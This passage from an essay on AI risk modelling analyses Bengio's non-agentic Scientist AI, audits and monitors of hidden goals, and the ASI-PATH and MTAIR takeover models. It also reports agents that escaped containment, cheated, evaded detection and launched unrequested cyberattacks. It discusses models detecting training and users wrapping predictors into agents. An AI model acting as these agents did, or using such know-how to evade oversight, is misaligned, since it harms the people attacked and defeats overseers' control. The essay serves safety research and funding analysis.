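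The Scientist AI is non-agentic mainly because of how it is trained. A system trained by reinforcement learning changes the world to increase its reward, whereas the Scientist AI only changes its own parameters to fit a fixed set of data, so no outcome in the world can improve its score. It also keeps no memory between questions, so it has nowhere to store a plan, and each question has a single correct answer, so it has no room to choose an answer based on the effects that answer would have.

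The last of these has an exception. If a question assumes something impossible, the conditional probability of any answer is zero divided by zero, so every answer fits the training objective equally well. A hidden agent could exploit that freedom. The designers would use a guardrail to reject questions whose premises have zero or very low probability.

Bengio and colleagues also argue that theories with a hidden agenda would be at a disadvantage. Longer theories get less weight, so ten extra bits of agentic instructions reduce a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024, and planning a takeover would use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. This argument is weaker than the one about training. An agent that predicted honestly until an important moment would lose little accuracy. The length penalty applies to the theories the system writes down, but an unwanted goal might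 sit in the network that evaluates them. Bengio and colleagues concede that this danger needs more research.

The plan may also be impractical, because the methods for sampling theories in this way have so far handled only specialised subjects, with theories short enough for networks much smaller than those of the leading AI companies.

### LawZero's safety argument and results

Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. Its main theoretical result so far is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) specify the earlier design more fully and try to bound the probability that training produces a dangerous system.

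In this version, a preparatory step called contextualisation rewrites the training text. "Red is the best color" becomes a record that a particular person said so, while verified measurements and proofs enter as plain facts. A Predictor then learns to assign probabilities to statements, helped by an Explainer that generates intermediate statements, much as a sketch of a proof can raise confidence in a theorem. Separate code that people can audit withholds any answer to which the Predictor assigns too high a probability of causing harm.

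The central requirement is consequence-invariance, which means that training never favours one Predictor over another because of what its answers would bring about. Even choosing among saved versions by how often their predictions came true after release would break this rule, because it would reward versions that made the world more predictable.

The bound itself is short:

$$P(\text{training yields a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

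$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors among all possible Predictors with the same score on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. In an invented example, at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous at any score and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, so the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a thousand.

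The argument for a tiny $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if the Predictor underestimates the danger on twenty separate questions, and it does so on any one question a tenth of the time. If we again assume the errors are independent, all twenty would coincide once in $10^{20}$, but a single mistaken belief behind all of them could make the probability as high as one in ten. The argument for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that consequence-invariant training gives no signal towards the dangerous Predictors, although it might favour them by accident. Neither factor can be measured yet, because contextualisation has no finished algorithm and no full system exists.

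The bound covers only the danger that a Predictor has unwanted aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues exclude unintentional mistakes, people using accurate answers to cause harm, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors.

LawZero has also published an experiment on ordinary language models. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, either by blanking out part of the activity or by adding noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models from three families could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use the blanking technique during training, so a model might be able to detect from its own internal activity that it is being trained. This is a reason to worry about T in current systems, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI.

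Testing the design itself requires more computing power. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation from the chip company NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components at scale. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports on the larger sum, in Canadian dollars, that will pay for the next phase.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Bengio and others, proposes a related approach that also needs a world model, but uses it to check another system. Developers would write a mathematical description of how an AI's actions affect the world and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then need to prove that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least bound the probability that it does not.

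The AI being checked may be an agent with any goals. So in the illustrative tree M does not change, and the verifier is an added safeguard, like a scrubber beside a full tank. If it checks every action, it covers both hidden goals and ordinary errors, so the share intercepted, $f$, is 1 and its ceiling is the whole 0.006. The miss probability $q$ is then mostly the chance that the world model or the specification leaves out the way the harm happens. The manager can value such a project with the audit formula.

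### Redrawing the tree

If a Scientist AI works as its designers intend, the illustrative tree no longer includes the hidden goal (M) or the tests that miss it (T). Ordinary error (E) remains, because a predictor can be confidently wrong about a drug or a bridge. Failed monitoring (D) and a late response (C) also remain, with the same illustrative values, but monitoring now means watching what people do with the AI's answers.

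This design creates several new routes to harm. A user can turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and reporting the result back (W, with an illustrative probability of 0.05). The chance that the resulting agent pursues something dangerous (G) is 0.10, the same as for M. People can also use accurate answers to cause harm, for example by designing a weapon (U, 0.003).

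Finally, a prediction can change what it predicts (I, 0.002). A published forecast that a bank will fail may cause a run that makes the forecast true. Two opposite forecasts might each come true if published, so even an honest predictor would have to choose between them. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 asking what would happen if nobody saw the answer. That removes the influence, but the answer may be wrong once people see it. The 2026 design lets the Predictor model the effect of its own answers and leaves any choice between self-fulfilling forecasts to the audited code.

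| Route to harm | Agentic system | Non-agentic design |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden goal | M·T·D·C = 0.005 | none |
| Ordinary error | E·D·C = 0.001 | E·D·C = 0.001 |
| User builds an agent | none | W·G·D·C = 0.0005 |
| Misuse of answers | none | U·D·C = 0.0003 |
| Prediction changes the outcome | none | I·D·C = 0.0002 |
| Total | 0.006 | 0.002 |

With these invented numbers, the new design has a third of the old design's risk. It would have only a sixth without the new routes, which add 0.001. Ordinary error's share of the total rises from a sixth to half, so a manager who adopted the design would have different priorities.

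The comparison slightly disfavors the new design because the old tree leaves out the chance that people misuse agents. It also favors the new design by setting the chance of a hidden goal to zero. If one non-agentic system in a hundred still had such a goal, and the tests and monitors worked as well against it as before, the total would be 0.0025.

### What the manager can credit

A design saves nothing until somebody uses it. Suppose that it exists and that 40 per cent of the illustrative deployments switch to it. The average risk becomes

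$$0.6 \times 0.006 + 0.4 \times 0.002 = 0.0044$$

which is a saving of 0.0016 per deployment, or 27 per cent.

This assumes that the deployments that switch were as risky as the rest. They probably were not, because it is easiest to give up an agent where the agent was doing little. Let $a$ be the share of deployments that switch, $h$ the share of the old risk that they carried, $R$ the old average risk and $r$ the risk of the new design. Then

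$$R' = (1-h)R + a r \qquad R - R' = hR - a r$$

If the 40 per cent of agents that switched had carried only 20 per cent of the old risk, the new average risk would be 0.8 × 0.006 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 0.0056. The reduction in average risk would then be 0.0004, a quarter of the first estimate. The replaced agents would have had an average risk of 0.003, and those still running would have an average of 0.008. Switching reduces risk only if the replaced agents' average risk was above the new design's 0.002.

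The credit also shrinks if other research succeeds. An agent that has passed the illustrative audit, which has a miss probability of 0.3, carries a risk of 0.0025. Replacing 40 per cent of such agents would reduce risk by only 0.0002.

These calculations depend on the design being useful enough for people to choose it, staying non-agentic when they use it, and replacing agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen makes the best-known case against expecting any of these conditions to hold.

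### Can it be as useful as an agent?

Gwern's economic objection is that people want things done, and advice is only a substitute. People who use Google Maps would rather be at their destination than have directions to it. A person who has to approve each step becomes the bottleneck. In high-frequency trading, if human oversight takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. People also stop adding much once the machine is good enough. When humans and computers first played chess as teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves. By about 2007, more and more of the wins came from mistakes by the humans on the opposing team.

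His other objection is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that chooses which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run will learn faster than one that makes none of these choices. And since an agent can always decline to act, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool at everything.

Much of this second objection relies on a different sense of "agent" from Bengio's. Gwern counts it as an action when a network attends to one part of its input, or when a training program selects its next example. Neither requires a preference about the state of the world, so the Scientist AI can do both. Bengio and colleagues also plan to have it propose experiments. A separate generator, trained on simulated results, would suggest the experiments most likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out. In the later version,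 the audited code can also use tools. The design does give up learning by trial and error in the real world, the last item on Gwern's list of useful actions. The argument that an agent can always imitate a tool also assumes that the agent learns when not to act, which is the difficulty M represents.

The evidence from 2026 favours agents but does not settle the matter. Google DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", an agentic workbench that searches the literature, runs computations and tries to prove theorems, scored 48 per cent on the very hard problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, according to R&D World. Other systems have since done far better. This score shows that search and tools help even in pure mathematics. But the same tools might help a predictor without goals just as much if audited code ran them, and nobody has yet built such a predictor at the scale needed for a comparison.

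The economic objection is harder to answer. In the illustrative model, where a serious harm costs $100 million, a switch that cuts one deployment's probability of serious harm from 0.006 to 0.002 is worth $400,000. A company that would lose less than that by giving up its agent ought to switch. But most of the $100 million may fall on other people, and a company that bears only a tenth of it will switch only if it would lose less than $40,000. Gwern's examples also suggest that the last agents to be replaced would be those in trading and warfare, where speed matters most and mistakes can be severe. If he is right, the reduction in risk will be nearer to 0.0004 than to 0.0016.

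### Does it stay non-agentic in use?

Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes, described tools and agents as sharing a first step, calculating which action would best serve some purpose. A tool then displays the result, while an agent carries it out. Karnofsky meant this as reassurance, since most software keeps the two steps separate. But it also means that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by adding the second step. The tool might even recommend doing so. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan within its owner's resources will identify itself as the most effective of those resources.

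In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident, and that asking it for plans of action could bring back the dangers of agents even without any reward. They propose putting a second copy of the Scientist AI in front of the first to withhold answers whose estimated probability of harm is too high. They add that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties. The 2026 bound does not cover agents that people build around the Predictor.

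In the illustrative tree, wrapped systems would contribute 0.10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the new design's risk if every user built an agent, and the other routes contribute 0.0015. The total is therefore 0.0015 + 0.01W, where W is the share of users who build agents. This equals the old design's 0.006 when W is 45 per cent. Above that, the new design is more dangerous than the one it replaced, because the developer tests an agentic system before release but nobody has tested the agents that users build afterwards.

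Control over the system matters as much as the number of users who try. If users could run it on their own computers, nobody would be monitoring them, and D would be 1 for the agents they build. With W still at 0.05, the risk from that route would rise from 0.0005 to 0.0025 and the total to 0.004, which halves the risk reduction from a 40 per cent switch. A developer can keep both W and D low by offering the predictor only as a service, without releasing its parameters, and refusing requests that look like one step of a longer plan.

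A wrapped predictor may be safer than an ordinary agent in one respect. Its goal is in the user's instructions, where an auditor can read it, so G need not be as high as M. This advantage disappears if the user has bad intentions.

### Does it replace agents or add to them?

Everything above assumed that each non-agentic system replaces an agent. Suppose instead that a thousand illustrative agents stay in use and companies also deploy 400 predictors for work that no AI did before. The agents still cause six harms and the predictors add 0.8, making 6.8 in total. The average risk per deployment falls from 0.006 to about 0.0049, but the number of harms rises by 13 per cent, so the manager should count total harms. With these numbers, the 400 predictors reduce harm only if more than a third of them replace agents.

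Better predictors might also speed up the agents. *LLMs as a planning overhang* describes how tools that plan well could accelerate later agents that use them. In the illustrative case where 400 deployments switch, adding 267 agents to the 600 that remain, a 44 per cent increase, would cancel the benefit. That is a large increase for one research project to cause, but not for an industry that is expanding its use of agents anyway. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* attributes the expansion to business sense, because users want systems that act.

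Companies have kept building agents despite serious incidents. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) reviews several months in which agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. In one of these attacks, about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined in targeting the AI company Hugging Face, according to an August 2026 investigation by the testing organisation METR. Such incidents are a reason to raise M, and therefore to place more value on a design that lacks it. They are also evidence that knowing about the danger does not by itself make companies give up agents.

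Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2025 paper that they hope governments will find it easier to agree on limits for agents if a safer system can provide many of the same benefits. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, although he expects the pressure to persist. So the displacement that the switching calculation depends on would probably come from rules that the design makes easier to accept, and a manager who expects no such rules should assume little displacement.

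LawZero no longer relies on non-agentic AI displacing agents. BetaKit describes the Scientist AI as a system to monitor agents and create guardrails for them, and the 2025 paper already listed this as one of its three main uses. In that role it is an added safeguard and does not remove the hazard. If the guardrail checks every action in all the illustrative deployments, $f$ is 1, and a $q$ of 0.5 would save 0.003, almost twice as much as the 40 per cent switch. It would match the switch even if it let through 73 per cent of the harmful acts that get past everything else. Non-agentic AI may therefore be worth more as a check on agents than as a substitute for them, and companies that adopted it would lose only the blocked actions. However, its value again depends on a miss probability. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as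 saying that the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, and LawZero has to demonstrate the method before anyone will pay to train it at that scale.

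## Adding the chance that research succeeds

Nobody has yet built an audit that misses only three in ten hidden goals, or trained a Scientist AI at full scale. The savings calculated so far depend on such safeguards existing and companies using them, so funding the research buys only a chance of those savings. Analysts can include that chance by adding a speculative branch, a part of the risk model for a safeguard or design that research may or may not deliver.

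### Two questions before the tree

The branch for research success comes before the rest of the model, like the start of an event tree. The analyst asks whether the research produces a working audit and, if so, whether the audit is ready and adopted in time for the deployment. If both happen, the analyst uses the tree that includes the audit. Otherwise, the analyst uses the old tree.

Let $p_s$ be the chance that the research works, $p_a$ the chance that a working audit is ready and adopted in time, and $R'$ the risk with the audit in place. Then

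$$\text{expected risk} = p_s p_a R' + (1 - p_s p_a) R$$

$$\text{expected fall} = p_s p_a (R - R')$$

For illustration, if $p_s$ is 0.3 and $p_a$ is 0.5, the audit is in place with probability 0.15. In the illustrative model, the audit lowers the risk by 0.0035, from 0.006 to 0.0025. The expected fall is therefore 0.15 × 0.0035 = 0.000525, and the expected risk is 0.005475.

That figure is an average over futures in which the risk is 0.0025 and futures in which it is 0.006, so no deployment will ever have it. A manager about to release a system without an audit faces a risk of 0.006, so the speculative branch, like an optimistic miss probability, belongs only in decisions about funding.

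The chance of success also changes how many deployments it takes for the research to pay for itself. At the illustrative prices used earlier, an audit with a miss probability of 0.3 is worth $150,000 per deployment after subtracting its running cost. If success is certain, $20 million of research pays for itself after 134 deployments. If the chance of a working, adopted audit is 0.15, it takes 889 deployments.

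### What the grant adds

Even this gives the funder too much credit if somebody else might have paid for the same work. Suppose that without the grant the research would still have had a 0.2 chance of success. The grant then adds only 0.1, and it earns

$$(0.3 - 0.2) \times 0.5 \times 0.0035 = 0.000175$$

which is a third of the first figure. The number of illustrative deployments needed to recover the $20 million rises to 2,667.

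Paying in stages reduces the expected cost. If the first $4 million were enough to show whether the method will work, the funder would spend the other $16 million only in the three cases out of ten where it does. The expected cost would be $8.8 million, and the grant would pay for itself after 1,174 deployments.

A grant can also bring forward a research success that would have happened later. The dates matter because safety measures help only if they arrive before the AI they are meant for, so an analyst needs probabilities by date for both. Barrett and Baum (2017) point out these race dynamics in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management*, a chapter about superintelligent AI. They sketch an event tree with a branch for each year from 2015 to 2100 in which a breakthrough in AI could occur. They note that several models projected when the AI would be invented, but that models of when safety measures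 would be ready were less developed.

The illustrative 0.5 for timely adoption can represent an average over several years. Suppose a company spreads its deployments evenly over five years, and the chance of having a working audit in place rises by 0.25 each year, from 0 in the first to 1 in the fifth. The average chance is 0.5. The table compares this timetable with two others, all with the same illustrative 0.3 chance that the research works.

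| Timetable | Average chance that a working audit is in place | Expected fall in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deployments spread over five years | 0.5 | 0.000525 |
| The same, with the audit a year earlier | 0.7 | 0.000735 |
| All deployments in the first three years | 0.25 | 0.00026 |

Getting the audit a year earlier adds 0.00021, which is more than the 0.000175 from raising the chance of success. A research group that already expects to succeed may therefore do more good by finishing sooner. But if companies deploy their systems sooner than expected, the research loses half its value.

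### A score for the missing audit

With the branch in the model, the missing audit finally has a row in the table of importance scores. Call the new event N, "no working, adopted audit", with an illustrative probability of 0.85. A hidden goal that fooled the tests now gets through if N occurs or if the adopted audit misses it. If N could not happen, the risk would fall from 0.005475 to 0.0025. N therefore accounts for 54 per cent of the risk, an FV of 0.54. (Adding up cut sets gives 0.63, because the rare event approximation works badly when an event is as likely as N.)

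N's FV of 0.54 depends on a guessed chance of getting a working, adopted audit, and a higher chance would lower it. The FV would be 0.58 if the chance were 0.01 and 0.41 if it were 0.5. FV measures how much risk would disappear if success were certain, so a high FV alone is not a strong recommendation. A nearly hopeless project scores higher than a promising one with the same aim.

The Birnbaum measure is more useful here. For N, it is the difference between the risk without the audit and the risk with it, which is 0.0035 whatever the probability of N. The grant lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.85, so it reduces the risk by 0.05 × 0.0035 = 0.000175, the same as before. A funder needs to know this reduction, which no importance score gives by itself.

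### Thirty links in ASI-PATH

Two projects have tried to include safety research in a model of AI catastrophe. The earlier one, ASI-PATH, models how a superintelligent AI could seize control from humanity. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2017) built it by combining a fault tree with an influence diagram, in which arrows show how one event or decision affects the chance of another. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions together, including that somebody builds an AI that can improve itself, attempts to contain it fail, and human attempts to make its goals safe fail.

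They then added five intervention nodes, which stand for things people could decide to do: set up boards to review risky research, encourage safety research, enhance human abilities, confine the AI, and use some AIs to restrain others. Each node has arrows to the failures it might make less likely.

Safety research acts on the failure to make the AI's goals safe. Barrett and Baum divide this failure by approach: mathematical proof before launch, training the AI towards safe goals while it improves itself, and anything else. Each approach can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is wrong, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each of these can happen before or during the AI's rapid improvement, which makes thirty basic events, and the node for safety research has a separate arrow to each.

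They drew thirty arrows instead of one because research may help much more in some places than in others. They suggest it might be fairly easy to persuade developers to at least attempt a proof before launch, but impossible to work out a missing theory in the time available once the AI is already improving itself.

The paper gives no probabilities, which Barrett and Baum leave to future work. Its variables are only true or false, and some of its gates are undecided. Computing the value of safety research from it would require two probabilities for each of the thirty events, one with the research and one without.

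In ASI-PATH, an approach fails if any one of its ten basic events occurs. If, for illustration, each event had a probability of 0.2 and they were independent, the approach would succeed 11 per cent of the time. Research that halved one of the probabilities would raise this to 12 per cent, and research that halved all ten would raise it to 35 per cent. That gain of 24 percentage points is nearly twice the sum of the ten separate gains, because reducing one probability helps more when the others are also lower. A funder who valued the ten projects one at a time would therefore underestimate their combined value.

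ASI-PATH's arrows represent research as a change in the probabilities of failures already in the tree, rather than as an event that succeeds or fails. This suits a broad programme that makes many things slightly better. The audit's separate branch for success suits a single device that either works or does not. Barrett and Baum warn that anyone who encourages research needs to know whether it would raise or lower the risk, so some of the thirty arrows could represent research that raises it.

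### MTAIR and the approaches nobody has thought of

The other project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks, began as an attempt to map the disagreements about catastrophic risks from AI. Its summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes a model that starts with general beliefs about intelligence, then covers how people might build machines that can do most human mental work and how such machines could escape control. One part of the model deals with the effect of safety research.

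In that part of the model, people can avoid a misaligned machine by never building one, by correcting its faults as they go, or by aligning it beforehand. The research used to align it beforehand can come from an existing agenda or from one that nobody has proposed yet, perhaps after a new insight or a change in how people build AI. Agendas not yet proposed have their own branch, so alignment can still succeed in the model even if every current agenda fails.

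The most detailed agenda in the model is iterated distillation and amplification, in which people work with many copies of an AI and then train a new AI to imitate the whole team. It succeeds only if the research finishes before the dangerous machines arrive, the best solution to the training problem is an AI that wants what its overseers want, and the result can compete with less safe systems. To compete, it can't cost far too much to train, run too slowly, or stop improving at some level of ability. The finishing date depends on investment and luck, and an obvious warning about AI could speed up the work. Finishing in time and being competitive together have the same role here as $p_a$ has for the audit.

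The MTAIR model gives each agenda a largely separate path to success, but interpretability research, which develops ways to look inside an AI, might help several agendas at once. The MTAIR team concluded that the structure did not suit such research, and covered some of its effects in a different part of the model, on whether trained systems develop goals of their own. An analyst who gave interpretability one path, as the audit example does, would miss whatever it contributes to the other agendas.

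MTAIR's structure, like ASI-PATH's, is more developed than its estimates. The software accepts probabilities, but the project needed experts to supply them. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, one of the project's posts, reports that the team had tried its elicitation methods only internally. It had started with a more basic task, asking people to sort cards bearing AI safety terms into groups and explain why, since experts who mean different things by a term cannot usefully give a probability for it.

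The team also wanted researchers to state their own odds of success, and wrote an example for an imaginary agenda. The agenda had a 5 per cent chance of producing a workable method within five years and a 10 per cent chance within twenty. With more resources, these rose to 20 and 30 per cent. The numbers are made up, but a funder could use estimates in this form to see how much extra money would raise the chance of success, which in this example is 15 percentage points within five years.

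### How panels valued energy research

People who evaluate energy research have put numbers on such branches. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007) assessed six research programmes at the US Department of Energy (DOE), including cleaner power from coal, carbon storage and hybrid cars. (The council is part of the National Academies and has nothing to do with the NRC that regulates reactors.)

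The council appointed a panel for each programme. The panels met twice, heard from the department's staff, and then built a decision tree with a consultant's help. The National Academies' *Guidance on Prospective Benefits Evaluation* told them to consider two main uncertainties: whether the research would succeed technically and whether the market would accept the result. These correspond to $p_s$ and $p_a$. For each combination of technical and market success, the panels calculated economic, environmental and security benefits, although they could describe some of the environmental and security benefits only in words.

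They did this with and without the department's support, and credited the programme with the difference. The National Research Council asked evaluators to consider whether somebody else would do equivalent work if the government did not. It also required them to measure a technology's economic benefit against the next-best alternative, a comparison that also applies to the audit. If companies have much better behavioural tests by the time an audit is available, the illustrative audit may save only 0.00175 instead of 0.0035, which would reduce the grant's contribution to 0.00009.

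The department had assumed that its programmes would meet their technical goals when it calculated their benefits, so its figures were closer to bounding estimates than to forecasts. Several panels concluded that the chance of meeting the goals on schedule was very small, but they also found that a programme could often produce significant benefits even if it achieved less than promised or took longer.

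This suggests adding a middle outcome to the audit's branch. Suppose that the research has a 0.3 chance of producing an audit with a miss probability of 0.3, and another 0.3 chance of producing a weaker one that misses 0.7. These save 0.0035 and 0.0015 in the illustrative model. With the same 0.5 for adoption, the expected fall is

$$0.5 \times (0.3 \times 0.0035 + 0.3 \times 0.0015) = 0.00075$$

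which is 43 per cent more than before. The gain is less secure than it looks, though, because at the illustrative prices the weaker audit does not cover its running cost, and a company might not adopt it.

The council noted that policy decisions outside research strongly influence the benefits of some programmes. The benefits of carbon storage depend on the size and timing of a carbon tax, but the tax would also encourage private companies to develop the technology themselves. Delaying the tax would therefore increase government research's share of progress. A law requiring audits before release would work the same way. It might raise the illustrative chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.9, which would make having an audit more valuable. But if it also led companies to do the research themselves, raising the chance of success without the grant from 0.2 to 0.28, the grant's value would be only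 0.00006.

Every panel used three scenarios for the future economy, including one with high oil and gas prices and one with limits on carbon. The council did not combine the results into a single figure, so decision-makers had to weigh the scenarios themselves. A funder of audits could likewise keep the table's fast and slow timetables separate, since the choice between them depends on the whole AI industry, which audit researchers have no special knowledge of.

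An expected value also doesn't show how risky a project is. The National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase One)* (2005) notes that a standard calculation treats a programme with high risk and high benefit like one with low risk and low benefit. In the illustrative model, the audit research has an expected saving of 0.000525. A project that was certain to prevent 52.5 per cent of ordinary errors would save the same amount, but the audit research has an 85 per cent chance of saving nothing. A funder with many projects may not mind, because ten unrelated projects with these odds would all fail only 20 per cent of the time. A company with money for one project might prefer the certain one.

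Another limitation is that the method estimates what a whole programme is worth, while a funder usually wants to know what the next million dollars would add. The council did not calculate this, and it warned against simply giving extra money to the programme with the highest ratio of benefit to cost. It thought the decision trees could still help by showing which actions would raise the expected benefit most.

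### Do long chains understate the odds?

A common objection to speculative branches is that research looks worse when an analyst lists more stages at which it could fail. The MTAIR team listed several ways interpretability might fail to help. An AI might learn to game the tools, the tools might not keep up with larger systems, or they might not work on the kind of AI people eventually build. If the research avoids each problem with probability two thirds, it avoids all three with probability 0.30, the figure used for the audit. An analyst who thought of three more equally likely problems would get 0.09 for the same research.

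The usual cause is that the analyst has not made each probability conditional on success at the earlier stages, as an event tree requires. An interpretability method that resisted gaming would probably have found something real about how the system works, which would improve its chances of working on larger systems and new designs. If the conditional probabilities were two thirds, 0.8 and 0.9, their product would be 0.48.

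Long chains also leave out other ways to succeed. A second, independent project with the audit's illustrative odds would raise the chance of at least one working, adopted safeguard from 0.15 to 0.28. MTAIR allows for other ways to succeed by including a branch for approaches not yet proposed. But these alternatives reduce the credit due to any particular project, so optimism about alignment as a whole is a weak argument for any one grant. If there were a 0.2 chance that something else would do the audit's job anyway, the audit grant would be credited with 0.00014 instead of 0.000175.

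Doubt about the probabilities themselves can push the answer either way. For two uncertain quantities,

$$E[p_s p_a] = E[p_s]\,E[p_a] + \text{cov}(p_s, p_a)$$

where $E$ is an average over the analyst's doubt and the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together. Suppose that the illustrative 0.3 and 0.5 are averages over two equally likely futures. If companies that take safety seriously both fund the research well and adopt its results, the pairs might be 0.4 with 0.7 and 0.2 with 0.3. The average product is then 0.17, so multiplying the averages understates the odds.

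Automated research could reverse this. In *AuditBench*, AI agents already do the auditing, and more capable agents might do much of the research. Fast progress in AI would then make success more likely and leave less time to use the result, so the pairs might be 0.4 with 0.3 and 0.2 with 0.7. The average product is 0.13, so the simple calculation is too optimistic. Cheap automated research would also make it easier for somebody else to do the work without the grant.

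Reporting a median instead of an average can make a long chain of uncertain steps look less likely than it is. MTAIR members later built a calculator that multiplies six probabilities to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. For one set of estimates, it gave 5 per cent when the inputs were treated as certain. As they increased the uncertainty in each input, the median fell to about 0.75 per cent, but the average barely moved. A funder who wants an expected saving needs the average.

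### Can anyone forecast research?

The odds in a speculative branch have to come from judgement. Barrett and Baum, in their chapter on risk analysis, cite a review by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, which found that forecasts of progress in AI had often been substantially wrong, even when experts made them. The MTAIR team called long-term forecasting in this field "extremely unreliable" and reported that two experts might commonly give answers as far apart as 15 and 80 per cent to the same question about AI risk. If the odds of success varied that much, the illustrative expected fall could range from 0.00026 to 0.0014.

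Even without an estimate of the odds, a decision to fund or reject a project implies that they are above or below some threshold, which the funder can calculate. For a company that expects 1,000 deployments, a working, adopted audit would be worth $150 million at the illustrative prices, so $20 million of research has to raise the chance of getting one by 13 points. If the chance of adoption is 0.5, the research has to raise the chance of success by 27 points. An expert who cannot say whether the true increase is 5 points or 15 can still say that the grant is not worth it to the company. If the whole industry expected 10,000 deployments, with the same chance of adoption, the threshold would be 2.7 points and either increase would justify the grant.

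This works only if the threshold falls outside the range of credible answers. If it falls inside, early tests can narrow the range. Barrett and Baum recommend building forecasts around intermediate steps that people can check. For example, a project that will eventually work might have a 0.8 chance of passing an early test on planted goals, and a project that won't work might have a 0.2 chance. Passing would raise the illustrative 0.3 chance of success to 0.63, and failing would lower it to 0.10. Paying for a pilot study would therefore give the funder a much better estimate.

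They also suggest that AI experts identify the steps a technology has to go through, and that experts in technological forecasting estimate how long such steps usually take and how much they cost. The MTAIR team similarly saw good reasons to think that generalist forecasters are better than specialists at giving well-calibrated numbers, though specialists would still have to define the questions.

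### When advocates set the odds

The people who know most about a project often want it funded, so the energy panels took information from the department's staff but made their own estimates. A single committee oversaw all six panels and gave them common scenarios, so that no programme could look better just because its evaluators had assumed a more favourable future. The council also asked for an explicit reason why the government should pay for each programme, and advised readers to check it.

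An independent panel is harder to assemble in a small field. The leading interpretability researchers know one another and compete for the same grants. Outsiders have less at stake, but the MTAIR team expected people not already concerned about some AI risks to struggle to answer questions about them, because the terms are unclear. A panel restricted to people who can answer would lean towards those who think the problem is real, and perhaps towards those who think they can solve it.

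One remedy is the risk analyst Roger Cooke's method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers are already known. Barrett and Baum describe this method and also a way to combine the experts' answers. Each expert states a judgement as if it were a number of successes in a number of trials, and the analyst adds these up.

Suppose an advocate of audits judges the chance of success as if they had seen 6 successes in 10 trials, and a sceptic as if they had seen 1 in 10. Pooling the two judgements gives 7 in 20, or 0.35. Giving the advocate half weight changes this to 4 in 15, or 0.27. If 4 of 30 comparable past projects had succeeded, adding them at full weight to the original judgements would give 11 in 50, or 0.22. This last step is the most valuable because nobody who wants the grant can change the record, although an advocate may argue about which past projects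 are comparable.

Barrett and Baum caution that averaging estimates can hide why people disagree. If the advocate says 0.6 and the sceptic says 0.1 because they disagree about whether an AI can learn to game an audit, their average of 0.35 matches neither view. The funder would do better to calculate the grant's value under each estimate, and to pay first for an experiment that tests whether an AI can learn to game the audit.

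## When the structure of the risk model is uncertain

Most of the calculations so far varied the numbers in the tree but kept its shape fixed. Analysts may also disagree about the shape, that is, which events belong in the tree and whether one safeguard backs up another or is useless without it. A research project can look excellent on one tree and worthless on another, and better probability estimates will not show which tree is right.

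### Numbers, structure and gaps

Reactor engineers have rules for distinguishing this kind of doubt from others. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, uses "parameter uncertainty" for doubt about the numbers in a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). For example, the illustrative M, the chance of a hidden goal, might lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.10, and analysts have mature methods for carrying such a range through a model. Completeness uncertainty is doubt about what the model leaves out. The analyst may know about the gap, as when a plant has no model of earthquake damage, or nobody may know about it.

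Model uncertainty arises when experts have not agreed on which of several reasonable ways to represent something. Some choices affect only how an analyst estimates the probability of a basic event. Others affect which events the model includes and how they combine, and uncertainty about these is structural uncertainty.

Drouin and colleagues give the example of a system that may need one pump or two. The answer changes the gate at the top of the system's fault tree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pump independently fails one time in a hundred. If one pump is enough, the system fails once in 10,000 times. If it needs both, it fails 199 times in 10,000. For a system that needs only one pump, an analyst would have to mistake a pump failure rate of 14 per cent for one of 1 per cent to make an equally large error.

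An analyst can use RAW to check quickly whether doubt about a single basic event matters. If a plant has a core damage frequency of 3 in 100,000 per year and the limit is 5 in 100,000, only an event with a RAW above 5/3, or about 1.7, could push the plant over the limit. The analyst can therefore ignore doubts that affect just one of the other events. This test doesn't work for doubt about the tree's logic, because RAW is calculated from the tree as drawn. The analyst has to redraw the tree for each credible alternative and recalculate the risk.

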